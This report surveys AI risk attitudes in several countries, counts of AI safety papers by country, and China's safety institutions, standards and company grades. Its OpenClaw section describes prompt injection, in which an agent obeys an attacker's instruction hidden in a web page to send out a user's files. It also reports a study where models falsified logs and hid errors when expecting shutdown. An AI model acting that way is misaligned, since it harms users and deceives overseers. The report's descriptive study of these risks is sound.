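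### Chinese and German judgements of risk

Brauner and colleagues studied how people weigh the risks of AI against its benefits. They recruited 52 people in Germany and 60 in China and showed each a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next decade. Participants rated how likely, how risky and how beneficial each development was, and how good or bad it was overall. The Chinese participants were more optimistic about the benefits to society, while the Germans were generally more cautious.

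The team then estimated how strongly perceived risk and perceived benefit each affected the overall verdict. For the Chinese participants, the coefficients were −0.463 for risk and +0.484 for benefit. Risk counted almost as much as benefit, so at least in this sample, Chinese optimism did not come from ignoring danger. For the Germans, the coefficients were −0.337 and +0.715, so benefit counted about twice as much as risk. The cultural explanation would predict the reverse, with the cautious Germans paying more attention to risk.

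The study is too small to support firm conclusions. Each statement received only about a dozen ratings per country, and the team chose both the participants and the two countries because they were easy to reach. Germany and China also differ in wealth, politics and media, so a difference between the samples may not be cultural.

Other comparisons that Brauner and colleagues cite suggest that culture is not the explanation, or at least not a simple one. Sindermann and colleagues (2022) found that Chinese participants accepted AI more readily than Germans but did not find the same difference in fear of it. Kelley and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 10,000 people in eight countries and found that worry was most prominent in the United States, Canada and Australia, and excitement in India, Brazil and Nigeria, which are all poorer but have little in common in religion or philosophy. Koreans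 stood out for describing AI as useful. S. Wang (2025) surveyed people in 20 countries, included Hofstede's dimensions of national culture (the standard scores for traits such as individualism), and found that age, sex and education explained most of the variation in attitudes.

### Three readings of Chinese optimism

China is the hardest case to explain without national culture, because its figures are so high. An essay in Asterisk discusses several other explanations, which can all be partly true.

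The first is people's experience of new technology. China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of it by 2025, and people who had never held a bank card went straight from cash to paying by phone. Someone who has lived through this has good reason to expect the next technology to help too. Enthusiasm for AI in India and Indonesia fits this explanation, but Poland's economy has also grown quickly since 1990, and only 50% of Poles told Ipsos that AI has more benefits than drawbacks.

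The second is fear of being left behind. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers in China's state sector had lost their jobs in the market reforms, while others, mostly on the south-eastern coast, grew rich. The anthropologist Xiang Biao describes the result as a "last bus" mentality, the belief that anyone who misses the current opportunity has missed everything. In 2023, over 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026, thousands queued outside technology companies to have the AI agent OpenClaw installed on their phones, despite official warnings about its security. A person in that queue might well tell a pollster that AI is beneficial, meaning that they can't manage without it. This explanation may also apply well beyond China. Ipsos found in 2026 that 79% of people in China use AI tools without always trusting them, the highest share in its Asia-Pacific comparison, but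 majorities in every other country in that comparison said the same. Koreans, who went through mass layoffs after the financial crisis of 1997, are also both excited about AI and gloomy about jobs.

The third is that China limits public criticism. Chinese censors and publishers have kept most accounts of the 1990s layoffs out of view, according to Asterisk, and official language presents technological progress as inevitable. This can affect both what people believe and what they will tell a pollster. Cui and Wu (2019) found that people in China who used media more saw more benefits in AI, but media use had no link to perceived risk. Brauner and colleagues, who cite this study, suggest that favourable coverage in state-controlled media may be the reason. Censorship can't be the whole explanation, since Koreans can criticise AI freely and 67% of them also see more benefits than drawbacks. But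 it could explain some of the gap between Korea's 67% and China's 85%.

### From public mood to research topics

Even if culture did determine public mood, researchers might ignore that mood. Public mood could affect their work in several ways. Voters can press a ministry to fund research on the harms they fear, customers can make a company test for those harms, and journalists influence which risks officials hear about.

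*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 31,252 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The researchers used an AI model to pick out reports of harm and sort them by type of risk. Socioeconomic and environmental risks, such as lost jobs and inequality, were the most common type overall, but Indian and Israeli outlets covered them substantially less than outlets in the other four countries did.

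That result fits poorly with the expectation that research priorities follow the news, because India's IT minister links AI safety above all to inclusion and fair access. But it is weak evidence about India as a whole. Most Indians get their news in other languages, and the team could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles it wanted, partly because of paywalls. The study also found a split within the United States that an average for "American culture" would hide. Right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use, and left-leaning ones about socioeconomic and environmental harm.

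There is very little direct evidence that public mood affects research. Brauner and colleagues cite one example, a study by Dumbach and colleagues (2021) that used interviews and similar material to compare German and Chinese healthcare companies. The German companies focused on the difficulties of using AI, while the Chinese companies focused on development and future research. Brauner and colleagues interpret this as public perception influencing behaviour. But stricter rules on medical data or less generous subsidies could make a German company cautious regardless of public opinion.

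There are also signs that public attitudes are only loosely linked to researchers' views and government policy. In 2024, Pew surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States and 5,410 American adults about the effects of AI over the next 20 years. According to Stanford HAI, 73% of the experts and 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. The two groups live in the same country, so researchers evidently don't just adopt the views of the public around them. Governments don't always act on public opinion either. ThePrint, an Indian news site, notes that India is one of the few countries where more people would prioritize regulating AI than innovation, yet it has passed only one AI-related law in a decade. Korea passed 17 in the same period, though far fewer people there than in most countries are mainly concerned about AI.

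A proper test would follow public opinion and research topics in the same countries over several years, to see whether grant applications or papers on a risk increase after the public starts to worry about it. Nobody seems to have done this, though India's jump in nervousness in 2025 would be a natural place to start. Existing figures allow a cruder test. If public mood steered research, then of the four countries, China would devote the smallest share of its AI research to safety and Japan the largest.

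## Counts of safety papers by country

Paper counts give little support to the idea that public attitudes toward AI influence research. From 2019 to 2024, about 1.2% of India's AI papers dealt with safety, compared with 1.5% of China's and 1.6% of Japan's. China and Japan have almost the same share, although their publics feel very differently about AI. The American share, 4.5%, does fit the idea, because Americans see the fewest benefits in AI, but funding could explain it equally well.

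The percentages come from counts by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's CSET. ETO applies the same method to every country, so its counts are the best available for this comparison, but it defines safety broadly.

### What ETO counts as a safety paper

ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job, with minimal harmful side effects, under real-world conditions. CSET staff labelled a sample of papers by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules for recognising safety papers, many of them based on keywords, and kept only the rules with a precision of at least 74% on test papers. It used these rules to roughly label a much larger set of papers, then trained a classifier on that set. The classifier sorted every English-language AI paper in ETO's database, so the results are estimates.

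ETO's definition of AI safety includes robustness to attacks and to unfamiliar data, explainability, bias, testing, monitoring and alignment. It excludes most work on privacy, general arguments about ethics, and the use of AI to solve safety problems elsewhere, such as detecting intruders in a computer network. It also excludes indirect effects on society, so a study of how AI might destabilise governments would not count, though a method to stop a credit-scoring model from discriminating would. Of the five families of risk, the definition covers reliability well, AI security and sociotechnical harm in part, and loss of control mainly through alignment. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which used an earlier edition of the data, lists data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias among the notable clusters. Someone who uses "AI safety" to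 mean only preventing loss of control would leave out most of these.

A paper counts for every country where at least one of its authors works. A paper by two researchers in Seoul and one in Tokyo adds one to both Korea's total and Japan's. A paper by an Indian engineer at a Californian laboratory counts toward the American total. Some papers have no recorded country, and work published only in Chinese, Japanese or Korean is missing.

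### Volume, growth and citations

The United States has 21% of the world's safety papers, China 12%, India 4% and Japan 2%. The table combines ETO's safety counts with ETO's totals for all AI research in the same years.

| Country | Safety papers, 2019–2024 | Growth | All AI papers | Safety share of AI papers | Highly cited safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 261,681 | 4.5% | 1,643 |
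| China | 6,772 | 365% | 459,932 | 1.5% | 916 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 186,797 | 1.2% | 100 |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | 57,389 | 1.6% | at most 99 |
| Korea | at most 931 | no figure | 47,772 | under 2% | 99 |

ETO lists only the top ten countries. Japan is tenth by number of papers, with 931, and Korea is not listed, so Korea has at most 931. Korea is tenth in the list of highly cited papers, and Japan is not listed there.

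ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* defines a highly cited paper as one among the 10% most cited of its publication year, so a country whose papers attract average attention should have about 10% of them in this group. The share is 13.5% for China (916 of 6,772), 13.9% for the United States (1,643 of 11,829) and 4.3% for India (100 of 2,327). Based on the limits in the table, at most 99 of Japan's 931 papers are highly cited, or 10.6%. Korea has 99 highly cited papers out of no more than 931, so its share is at least 10.6%. Korea's total is probably lower than 931. About 14.5% of its AI papers in general are highly cited, and if the same is true of its safety papers, it published nearly 700.

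China's share of highly cited papers is close to that of the United States only in safety research. Across all AI research, 16.4% of American papers and 13.0% of Chinese papers are highly cited. Papers with both American and Chinese authors count for both countries, so a few well-known collaborations may have narrowed the gap in safety. India's safety papers do worse than its AI papers in general, of which 6.1% are highly cited. The newness of India's safety research doesn't explain this, because the measure compares papers only with others from the same year. It does affect the average number of citations (13 per paper for India, 35.5 for China and 48.1 for the United States), since newer papers have had less time to be cited.

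India's growth rate is high partly because it started from so few papers. If its output grew at a steady rate, the six-year total implies about 65 safety papers in 2019 and about 1,000 in 2024. On the same assumption, China published about 2,100 in 2024 and the United States about 2,500, so China was closer to the United States that year than the six-year totals suggest. Between 2019 and 2024, safety's share of AI papers rose about fivefold in India, doubled in China and Japan, and rose by about a quarter in the United States.

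Companies publish a modest part of this work. The Chinese companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are among the ten companies with the most safety papers, but no Japanese, Korean or Indian company is. Companies in these three countries may still do safety work that they don't publish.

### The specialisation ratio

China publishes more AI papers of almost every kind than other countries, so its large number of safety papers may only reflect its size. A specialisation ratio corrects for this:

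specialisation ratio = country's share of the world's safety papers ÷ country's share of the world's AI papers

A ratio of 1 means that a country gives safety the same weight as the world does. China has 12% of safety papers and 25% of AI papers, so its ratio is 0.48. The original counts are better for countries with small shares, because ETO rounds shares to whole percentages. Japan's rounded shares, 2% and 3%, would give a ratio of 0.67, but its counts give 0.53. This calculation uses world totals of about 56,000 safety papers and 1.84 million AI papers, inferred from ETO's counts and shares.

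The next table adds ratios for two topics that ETO tracks separately. "Adversarial machine learning" is largely about attacks that fool AI systems and defences against them. "AI + cybersecurity" covers AI research connected with computer security in general.

| Country | AI safety | Adversarial machine learning | AI + cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| China | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
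| India | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Korea | at most 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Japan | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

All four Asian countries are well below average on safety. China, India and Korea are slightly above average on adversarial machine learning, so their low safety ratios don't reflect a general lack of interest in what can go wrong with AI. Their researchers seem to prefer problems that involve an attacker. Japan is below average on all three measures.

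India has the clearest preference, which is for research on AI and cyber defence. It leads the world in ETO's count of papers on the subject, with 4,162 (23%), ahead of China with 2,852 and the United States with 2,370. Much of this research probably uses AI to protect networks, which is outside ETO's definition of safety. Training a model to detect intruders, for example, is security work, but the danger comes from the intruder rather than the AI.

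China has 8,984 papers on adversarial machine learning, more than its 6,772 on safety altogether, so ETO can't be counting all of them as safety research. The topic may include generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing images that has little to do with attacks despite its name. Papers without a recorded country count towards the world totals but not towards any country's. If they are more common in safety than in other AI research, every safety ratio in the table is too low, though the order of the countries would stay the same.

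### Why both shares must come from one dataset

The ratio makes sense only if the same people counted safety papers and AI papers in the same way. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, puts China's share of AI papers at nearly 36% in 2025. Dividing ETO's 12% by this figure would reduce China's ratio from 0.48 to 0.33 without any change in Chinese research.

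Hung's figure covers a single recent year and comes from another database. He also uses fractional counting, which divides each paper among its authors. In his example, a paper with four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France counts as four sixths of a paper for the United States and one sixth for each of the others. ETO would count it as a whole paper for each of the three countries. Fractional counting better measures how much work each country did, while ETO's method better measures how many papers each country contributed to. A country that often joins large foreign teams will look bigger in ETO's data.

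Even two editions of ETO's own data are not directly comparable. In the earlier edition, covering 2018 to 2023, the United States had 30% of about 45,000 safety papers, or roughly 13,500. In the newer one, covering 2019 to 2024, it had 11,829. A real decline is unlikely to be the main reason, because 2024 should have produced many more papers than 2018, the year it replaced. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on where authors work, which probably accounts for much of the difference. China's share was 12% in both editions, so comparing them would make the American lead appear to have shrunk sharply within a year.

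### Frontier safety papers in China

ETO's definition is too broad to show how much work concerns the most capable models. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, gives a narrower count. It covers papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 that had substantial contributions from Chinese authors and studied large general-purpose models or AI models for scientific research. It excludes safety research on smaller models.

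Concordia AI found an average of nearly 15 papers a month in the last six months of that period, up from six a month in the seven months before. The later rate would give China about 180 papers a year, but ETO's total for China averages more than 1,100 a year. Most of what ETO counts as Chinese safety research is therefore probably about something other than frontier models, such as bias in a face-recognition system.

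The number of Chinese AI safety papers has kept rising. Concordia AI's July 2026 report counted about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). If the counts are taken at face value, output nearly quadrupled in two years, but the last two figures are for single months, which can be unusually high or low around conference deadlines.

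Concordia AI sorted the papers of 2023 and 2024 into alignment, robustness, monitoring and "systemic safety", which includes deepfake detection, watermarks for AI-generated text and the misuse of AI in science. Alignment was the largest category. It had expanded from improving learning from human feedback to new questions, such as how to make a model forget dangerous knowledge and whether values learned in one language carry over to another. Earlier tests of models mostly covered toxic, biased or forbidden content, while newer ones also covered power-seeking and help with chemical or biological weapons. American researchers associate these subjects with catastrophic risk, so at least some Chinese groups share that agenda. Few of the papers covered interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a model.

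### Topics worldwide

A 2026 classification of papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, gives a world baseline for these topics. A language model classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by title and abstract. It labelled 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety and put fairness and ordinary reliability in separate classes. This definition of AI safety is much closer to Concordia AI's than to ETO's.

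| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Robustness to attacks | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check) | 164 | 7% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
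| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do) | 9 | 0.4% |
| Seven other topics | 116 | 5% |

Interpretability is the largest topic worldwide but was a minor one in Concordia AI's data. Part of the difference arises because Concordia AI excluded work on smaller models, which much Chinese interpretability research uses. The periods also differ, as almost three quarters of the safety papers in the conference data are from 2025 and 2026, after Concordia AI's breakdown ended.

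Safety's share of accepted papers at these conferences rose from 4.2% in 2024 to 8.3% in 2026. The number of safety papers rose from 370 to 999, even though the 2026 count doesn't yet include NeurIPS. The rise in Chinese frontier safety papers is therefore at least partly part of a worldwide increase. Most of the growth came from researchers with no known link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. Of the 954 safety papers checked for 2026, 150 had such a link. Countries with few such organisations can evidently still increase their output.

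Very few papers from any country deal directly with models that deceive people or escape their control. Of the 2,328 papers, 43 are about scheming or control. A country that produced 2% of the world's safety papers, and whose researchers chose topics in the same proportions as researchers elsewhere, would have about one conference paper on these two topics in eight years. Finding no Japanese or Korean papers on scheming is therefore almost no evidence of national attitudes. Conference counts also miss some of this research, which often appears as preprints, company reports or blog posts.

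The conference classification isn't broken down by country, and nobody appears to have published counts of frontier safety papers by topic for Japan, Korea or India. The nearest substitute is ETO's separate counts for security topics, but these can't show, for example, whether Korean researchers favour alignment over interpretability.

### The Global Index for AI Safety

Some comparisons combine papers with other evidence in a single score. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rates 40 countries. Zeng Yi's Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing produced it with a research centre that he directs at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A national science programme and the city of Beijing funded the work.

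The index has six parts: the risk environment (cybersecurity and reported AI incidents), safety institutions, laws and technical frameworks, research, international participation, and preparation for existential risk. In February 2025 China scored 72.7 out of 100, third behind the United States (76.0) and Britain (74.6). Korea was fourth with 70.3 and Japan fifth with 66.6. India was fifteenth with 27.5.

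The index counts 784 safety papers for India, more than Korea's 653 or Japan's 604. India still scores low because the index lists no Indian safety institute, safety law or technical framework, while the other three countries have all of these. By the index's own description, these laws are mostly about cybersecurity, and the only ones it cites for Japan and Korea are general cybersecurity bills. The large gap between India and the others therefore reflects which governments had set up institutions and passed certain laws by early 2025, and shows little about what researchers study.

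The paper counts in the index also differ sharply from ETO's. China is slightly ahead of the United States, with 9,521 papers to 9,319, or 28.8% of the total for the 40 countries. Dividing that share by ETO's 25% for all AI papers would give China a specialisation ratio of 1.15, above the world average, whereas ETO's safety counts put it at half the average. The index takes its papers from DBLP, a computer science database, and picks out safety papers with keywords and a language model. It includes privacy and data security, its second-largest topic, which ETO mostly leaves out. A strong Chinese interest in privacy technology could explain part of the difference, but the index doesn't publish its topics by country. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, uses a still broader category, governance, which includes safety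 and made up 14% of AI papers in 2024. In ETO's data, safety alone makes up about 3% of AI papers.

The *Global Index for AI Safety* finds preparation for existential risk lacking in all 40 countries. Government strategy makes up 60% of this part of the score, and the index found no government with such a strategy. The other 40% comes from grades that the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, gave six AI companies for their plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Anthropic did best with a D+, and China's Zhipu AI got an F. None of the six companies was Japanese, Korean or Indian, so this part of the score contains no evidence on industry in those three countries.

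## China: the institutions that study AI risk

Universities and state-backed laboratories publish much of China's research on the safety of frontier models. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, contrasts this with the United States, where the leading AI companies publish far more safety research than Chinese ones do. University presidents in China are generally Communist Party officials, and research priorities tend to follow national objectives, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. The government also consults academics on AI policy more than it does company executives. The opinions of a small number of senior scientists therefore influence both what their institutions study and what officials hear.

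### Early doubts about strong AI

In the 2010s several of these scientists thought strong AI was too remote to plan for. Nanjing University's *Professor Zhi-Hua Zhou, Active Both in Cutting-Edge Research and Science Popularization* reproduces a November 2017 People's Daily profile of the machine-learning researcher Zhou Zhihua. Zhou said that people often saw strong AI in science-fiction films, while scientists mostly worked on "weak AI", which imitates particular human abilities. That year, Wu and colleagues credited Chinese industry insiders with a "calm understanding" of AI at a time of worldwide excitement.

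Officials heard a similar message in a lecture to the Standing Committee of China's legislature by Tan Tieniu, a computer-vision specialist and senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In the text, published as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018), he lists among harmful misconceptions the idea that robots will rule the world within 30 years and enslave people. He mentions loss of control only in a list of possible social problems that also includes lost privacy and financial speculation.

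Tan had hardened his view by the time of a forum that Zhao (2022) reports in *Inspired, but not mimicking*. He called AI with the whole of human intelligence "neither possible nor necessary" and argued against making it a major research direction. Zhou saw no need for self-conscious machines that might disobey or replace people. He was worried about control too, but his answer was to avoid building such machines, which would remove the need to fund research on restraining them.

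There were exceptions. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang wrote a long essay on the risks of superintelligence, which Ding translated in *ChinAI Newsletter #14*. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, wrote about a machine "superbrain" in 2015. According to Logogram, he saw no fundamental barrier to machines that surpass the human brain and was mostly hopeful about them.

### How warnings became respectable

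In 2021 Huang and six colleagues published one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of AGI. They warned that if AI went through an intelligence explosion, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without countermeasures. The countermeasures they proposed were vague. Logogram points out that the paper recommends evolutionary algorithms for giving AI human values, then calls this extremely difficult and concludes that only emulating a whole brain would work. The proposals probably mattered less than Gao Wen's name on the paper. Gao was a dean at Peking University and had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership body.

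The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 prompted open discussion of the subject. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory that Huang has led, held a full-day forum on frontier safety with Western researchers. Later that year Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, joined Xue Lan and several foreign scientists in a paper urging large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao said that "we are going to be eliminated" if people do nothing.

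Few sceptics seem to have changed their minds. Most of the scientists who spoke up had been interested for years: Huang since 2015, Yao since about 2020, and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, since 2016 by his own account. They disagree about timing. At the 2024 conference Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen called for an urgent shift of research towards safety. In a December 2025 lecture summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua put AGI 15 to 20 years away, but judged that the threat of AI-assisted chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks had already risen from low to medium.

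Zhang Bo, who helped start AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, came to AI risk through faults in existing systems. He said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines became as intelligent as humans, but had already lost it while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks are hard to control. He treats loss of control as much closer to ordinary unreliability than most American writers do, which gives engineers a problem they can work on now.

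Some of this public concern may be insincere. Logogram suspects that a few scientists comment on AI safety to join a global class of farsighted experts, and notes that Zhang Bo is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security. However, most of the statements Logogram collected were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad, so they are unlikely to be propaganda for foreigners. The work of the scientists' own institutions is a better test of their sincerity. Shanghai AI Laboratory under Zhou Bowen does a lot of safety research. BAAI has produced little, although Huang signed the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

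The official press now also prints such views. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) has excerpts from an interview in which Zeng Yi told a People's Daily commentator that superintelligence could have catastrophic consequences and that it would be better to slow down. China Daily added that the views were not necessarily its own.

### Who does what

Shanghai AI Laboratory is one of China's most productive groups in technical safety research, and Logogram credits it with much of the country's best work on tests for dangerous capabilities. It trains its own language models, so its staff can examine a model's inner workings and training history, which outside testers rarely can. Zhou Bowen's guiding idea, the "AI-45° Law", is that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. Safety and capability have no common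 unit, so the law is more a slogan than a measurement. Zhou also promotes a line of research called SafeWork as a move from "making AI safe" to "making safe AI". Logogram finds that SafeWork's main model, SafeWork-R1, was trained much like other frontier models.

Tsinghua has the best political and foreign connections. Yao heads its College of AI, and Xue Lan's institute works on governance and international standards for evaluation. CISS, the centre of former vice-minister of foreign affairs Fu Ying, produced the glossary of AI risk. Technical groups at Tsinghua and Peking University also publish on safety. In early 2026, a Tsinghua team and the company Tencent examined risks that arise during a model's training, and a Peking University team looked for safety mechanisms inside finished models.

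Zeng Yi made his career at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where he worked on brain-inspired AI. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI, which functions as a safety institute for the city. His group studies autonomous agents, AI in science and existential risk.

Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Shanghai builds the infrastructure for testing models, while Beijing decides which risks to test for and why. This division is real, but the two cities' roles overlap. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote a 2024 policy report that called on governments to fund safety research as a public good, and Beijing-AISI builds testing tools.

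The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is the industry ministry's think tank. It tests models, helps write standards and works with an industry alliance that collects safety pledges from companies. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its main safety benchmark. The results it published in 2025 covered only invented facts and the security of coding models. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 leave out much of what it added.

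Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, is the outsider in this group. Its founder, Brian Tse, used to be an investment banker, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025). It does advisory work, organises meetings between Chinese and foreign experts, and keeps a database of over 700 Chinese papers on frontier safety. Its newsletter is a main English-language source on Chinese AI safety. Concordia AI has an interest in the field's growth, so its choice of what to report may make the field look more active than it is, although it regularly points out gaps.

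### A safety institute without staff

When Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, several Chinese groups began to want one. Organisations in Beijing and Shanghai put themselves forward during 2024, and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese institute. In September, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but months passed without an official announcement.

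The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in February 2025 at a side event that Xue Lan's institute and the Shanghai Qizhi Institute hosted during the AI summit in Paris. Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* reports that when someone in Paris asked why China had no safety institute, Fu answered that China had established this network, with government support, and that it was equivalent to other countries' institutes.

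Its members include Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, and Zeng Yi is among its experts. Singer and colleagues were surprised that the China Center for Information Industry Development is also a member, since this industry-ministry body has little to do with AI safety. They suggest that it provides administrative support or represents development interests in a group otherwise made up of people focused on safety.

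The government has not explained why it accepted a network instead of creating an agency. Singer and colleagues think a network spared the government from choosing a winner among rival institutions and left it free to decide later. Several parts of the Chinese state compete to lead on AI, so a new agency would have needed an agreement among them. Canada, France and India had also set precedents by spreading the task across existing organisations.

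CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. In mid-2025 it had no apparent budget or staff of its own. Its website was only in English, and its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua. The British institute had started with £50 million a year and by then had over 100 employees. Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA does not test models, though some of its members do.

Singer and colleagues consider CnAISDA promising because the people it elevates appear to be worried about catastrophic risks and can now speak for China. They also note that at a study session on AI in April 2025, the Politburo warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But they believe the government backed CnAISDA mainly to secure a place in international talks, and they had seen no resulting change in domestic policy.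 Their later article, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025), still describes obstacles to turning ambition into influence.

The document that CnAISDA handed out in Paris differs in its English and Chinese versions, perhaps because they address foreign and domestic audiences. The English version proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls only for early warnings about such systems, which is a vaguer proposal because it includes no threshold that others could check.

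### From a scientist's worry to a national standard

Ideas from Chinese expert committees can reappear in statements by the country's leaders. In 2021 a science ministry expert committee chaired by Xue Lan published ethical norms that included keeping AI "always under human control". Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 repeated the principle, as did Xi at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This doesn't prove that the committee persuaded him. Sheehan warns that when party leaders spoke of "controllable" AI in the past, they seemed to mean national control over the technology.

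Standards are a more practical route, because they tell engineers what to do. China's main standards body for AI safety is TC260, a national committee whose field is cybersecurity. On 20 March 2026 it set up a working group for AI safety, WG9, with Zhou Bowen as chair. The four vice-chairs come from these bodies:

- CNCERT, the national team for cybersecurity emergencies
- CAICT
- the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security
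- the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center

Three of these four bodies deal with attacks, crime or the security of information systems, and none is a university. People with that background know a lot about hackers and leaked data, so they will find it natural to propose standards on them and have less reason to propose a test of whether a model hides its aims. TC260's six priorities for 2026 fit this expectation: security grades for AI applications, a measure of organisations' security capability, human-like chat services, agents, guardrails, and data protection. None is specifically about loss of control or help with weapons, though work on agents could include loss of control.

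However, TC260 published that list only four days after WG9 first met, so the new leaders can hardly have shaped it. The preference for problems that involve an attacker also predates WG9, since it appears in the counts of Chinese papers. Zhou Bowen asked at the first meeting for early attention to frontier risks, and WG9 has since admitted Concordia AI as a member. The group's own plan for future standards will be a better test of his influence.

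### OpenClaw: from a craze to a research topic

In early 2026 the open-source agent OpenClaw became very popular in China. As well as answering questions, an agent acts for its user, for instance by reading email or running programs, so its mistakes have direct consequences. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, it may obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden there, such as to send out the user's files. Engineers call this prompt injection.

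Official warnings came quickly. On 5 February the industry ministry flagged security risks in some versions of OpenClaw in its vulnerability database. In mid-March CNCERT warned of prompt injection, malicious plug-ins and agents that misunderstand what users want. A week later the Ministry of State Security warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation, in a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" whose title plays on the agent's lobster mascot. WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on the CNCERT warning over 100,000 times.

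Researchers and standards writers followed. Tsinghua and the company Ant Group proposed a five-layer security framework, Beijing-AISI built a security audit tool, and CAICT worked with two universities to find and patch a vulnerability. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, using and removing OpenClaw safely, then published a 90-page study of agents in general. The study lists 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Most of the threats are operational, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. In guidelines issued in May, the internet regulator and other agencies told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents.

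This research began before the OpenClaw craze. Thirteen Chinese companies had signed commitments on agent safety by early February, and work on national standards for agents was already under way. The craze made the work more urgent because officials could point to a product that millions of people were thinking about instead of a hypothetical machine, and because the risk fell under familiar ministries.

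Some of the agent papers from these months study more than hacking. A team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten frontier models tasks that they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. Some falsified logs and hid errors when they had reason to expect a shutdown. Better reasoning didn't reduce the misbehaviour, and it made the models break rules more openly. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai found almost the opposite pattern, in which weak agents did harm through incompetence while stronger ones disguised their misbehaviour as legitimate work. The two teams built different tests, so the results need not conflict. Both studies concern loss of control, and agent security has given Chinese researchers an officially welcome way to study it.

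### What Chinese companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies, three of them Chinese, on evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic came first. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), one of the Chinese companies, came fifth, just behind Meta.

| Area | Anthropic | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | D+ | D- | D- | F |
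| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | D- | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C- | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | D+ | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D+ | D | D | D- |

None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. In May 2024 Z.ai became the first Chinese company to sign the international commitments from the Seoul summit, which include a pledge to produce such a framework, and it has not kept that pledge. The reviewers also criticised the Chinese companies' "complete passivity" in leaving existential safety entirely to the government.

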